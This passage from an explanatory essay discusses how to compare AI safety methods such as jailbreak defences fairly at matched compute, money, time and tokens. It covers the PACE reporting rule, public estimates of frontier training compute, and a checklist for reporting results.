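The same reversal can happen with safety methods. Suppose a chatbot has to decide whether a request is an attack. Method A makes one call, in which the model reads the request and a safety policy, then reasons at length. Method B makes five short calls at once and takes a majority vote. Both use the same model, which writes 100 tokens per second. Reading costs $1 per million tokens and takes negligible time, and writing costs $5 per million. All the figures are invented:

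| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Wait | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full length | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4.2 cents | 80 s | 8% |
| A, shortened | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.2 cents | 20 s | 15% |
| B, five calls | 9,500 | 500 | 1.2 cents | 1 s | 12% |

With 10,000 tokens each, A wins by 4 points. It also wins at equal FLOPs, because reading and writing a token take about the same computation. With a budget of 1.2 cents each, B wins by 3 points, because the model only reads most of B's tokens, and those cost less than the tokens it writes. A 20-second limit also favours B, which needs only one second.

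Both results are correct. A researcher asking whether long reasoning uses computation better than voting should compare the two at equal token counts. A company whose users are waiting for replies should choose B.

### PACE's resource list and directional rule

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE (short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) avoids relying on a single unit. It asks researchers to record six resources for each system:

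1. thinking tokens
2. total tokens, read and written
3. money
4. elapsed time
5. independent samples
6. calls to outside tools and verifiers, such as a search engine or a program that tests code

For each resource, they also state whether they controlled it, matched it approximately, measured it without matching it, or did not report it. Differences in tools are easy to overlook. One multi-agent system in PACE's audit appears to lead by 96.5% to 57.0%, but the two sides did not have the same tools. PACE covers systems that use extra computation when answering, so a comparison of training methods would also need to list training compute and human labels.

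Real systems can rarely match on all six, so researchers declare before seeing any results which resources the comparison will match. PACE then applies a directional rule:

- **A gain is shown** if the new method scores higher than a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource.
- **A gain is ruled out** if a baseline that used no more of any declared resource did at least as well.
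- **The result is undetermined** in all other cases.

In the invented example, whether full-length A shows a gain over B depends on which resources are declared. If tokens are the only one, the gain is shown, because B used just as many and did worse. If money is also declared, the result is undetermined because B spent less than A. Settling it would require testing B with 4.2 cents, enough for 17 calls. Shortened A shows no gain over B when the declared resources are money and time, because B used no more of either and did better.

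Whether SAFFRON-1 counts as a gain also depends on the list. Best-of-N needed about three times as much computation to stop as many attacks, so it let more through even when it used somewhat more computation than SAFFRON-1. SAFFRON-1 therefore does better at equal answering FLOPs. If the list also includes training compute, the result is undetermined, because only SAFFRON-1 has to train a new scorer. A deployer who knows how many prompts to expect can then settle the matter by calculating whether the compute saved in answering them exceeds the compute used for training.

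Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to the 516 multi-agent configurations in the audit. The rule excluded a gain for 356, showed one for 51 and left 109 undetermined. A gain shown this way is only over the baseline tested, since a better way to use the same resources may exist. The scores also have to differ by more than chance would explain.

The rule can mislead if extra resources make the baseline worse. In the debate experiment with split evidence, a vote over 30 answers did worse than a vote over 5, so raising the baseline's budget increased debate's lead from 10.5 to 17.2 points. Best-of-N and adversarial training can also get worse when they run too long. Researchers should let the baseline use up to the full budget but stop earlier if that works better, and they should choose the stopping point on separate questions.

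### What outsiders cannot match

Developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing such figures puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate compute from partial information. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a peak speed of 312 TFLOP per second, those chips could do about $6.4\times10^{25}$ FLOPs in 95 days. Training uses only part of that capacity, and changing the assumed share from 30% to 50% alone raises the estimate by two thirds, from $1.9\times10^{25}$ to $3.2\times10^{25}$ FLOPs.

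Such estimates can also be consistently wrong in one direction. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In March 2025, Anthropic had already told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick reproduced in Willison (2025).

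Kaplan disclosed a ceiling for most models but no figure for any particular one, so a match is still not possible. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov responded by halving his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. He still had to guess which models fall below the ceiling. He also changed his assumption about numerical precision from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. By his figures, older Nvidia chips do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the newer Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast. Readers therefore can't reliably estimate chip time from a FLOP count unless the developer also gives the precision.

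Exact figures would not make models from different years comparable either. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so the same training compute now produces a more capable model. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, cannot replace compute as the quantity to hold equal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, based on Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

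Outsiders can avoid much of this by using the same released model in both arms. Both arms then have the same training compute, even though nobody outside the company knows the amount. This works for testing prompts, best-of-N and debate, but it cannot separate the causes of o1's lead over GPT-4o. With a closed model, outsiders can still match tokens, money and elapsed time, though they usually can't convert tokens to FLOPs without the parameter count. Open pipelines such as Tülu 3 are much better for controlled tests of training methods.

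### The case against strict matching

Some methods are valuable because they turn extra compute into safety. SAFFRON-1, for example, let through far fewer attacks when it used a wider beam. A comparison that limited every system to the compute of a single reply would miss this benefit. Deployers also choose whole systems, so a company that can pay for ten times the compute per reply may not care whether the safest system would still be safest with less.

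Strict matching can also produce a baseline that nobody would use. Dehghani and colleagues describe how the Perceiver IO paper matched compute by shrinking its baseline, BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while its own model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Beating such a small BERT is little evidence that the model would beat a full-sized one.

The reply to the argument about extra compute is that a deployer could use that compute in other ways. Suppose a method takes ten times the computation of a single reply and lowers attack success from 20% to 12%. If best-of-10 lowers it to 11%, the deployer should use best-of-10. If best-of-10 only reaches 18%, because its scorer keeps overrating the same bad answers, the new method lowers attack success by 6 points more than best-of-10 does. The method's gain over a single reply is 8 points in both cases, so only the comparison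 at equal compute shows which system to choose.

This reply requires that the baseline be allowed to use the same budget in the best known way, but not that both systems have the same design. If the only way to equalise compute is to severely weaken one system, Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing several imperfect matches. They also reject claims that a method performs almost as well as another with much less training compute if nobody has tuned the other method to use less compute. The slower method might do just as well on a short schedule designed for it.

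The argument about packages holds for a buyer comparing finished systems at a realistic budget, but not for a researcher who wants to credit a gain to one ingredient.

### What to report

PACE ends with a reporting card, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that critics could use such a checklist to dismiss a system because its log is incomplete. Researchers should therefore mark unmeasured items as unknown instead of guessing or leaving them out. For safety methods, the earlier cases suggest a list like this:

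1. **The matched quantity.** Name it, give the reason for choosing it, and choose it before seeing the results.
2. **The other resources.** Give the amounts for both systems, including training compute, tokens, money and elapsed time.
3. **What the counts include.** Scorers, critics, tokens read and the training of any new scorer all belong in the total.
4. **Attempts.** State how many settings, prompts and designs each side tried. In PACE's simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, ignoring the cost of the search led to false gains 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the baseline had the same chance to search.
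5. **Sources of help.** Name the base model, the reward model, and whoever wrote or labelled the training data, since a strong teacher can account for nearly all of a gain.
6. **Several budgets.** Show scores at more than one level of the matched resource, because the ranking may reverse.
7. **Uncertainty.** Repeat training with several seeds, and give an interval for the difference between the systems.
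8. **Refusals and judges.** Report how often each system refuses harmless requests, and how accurate the judge is on each system's answers.
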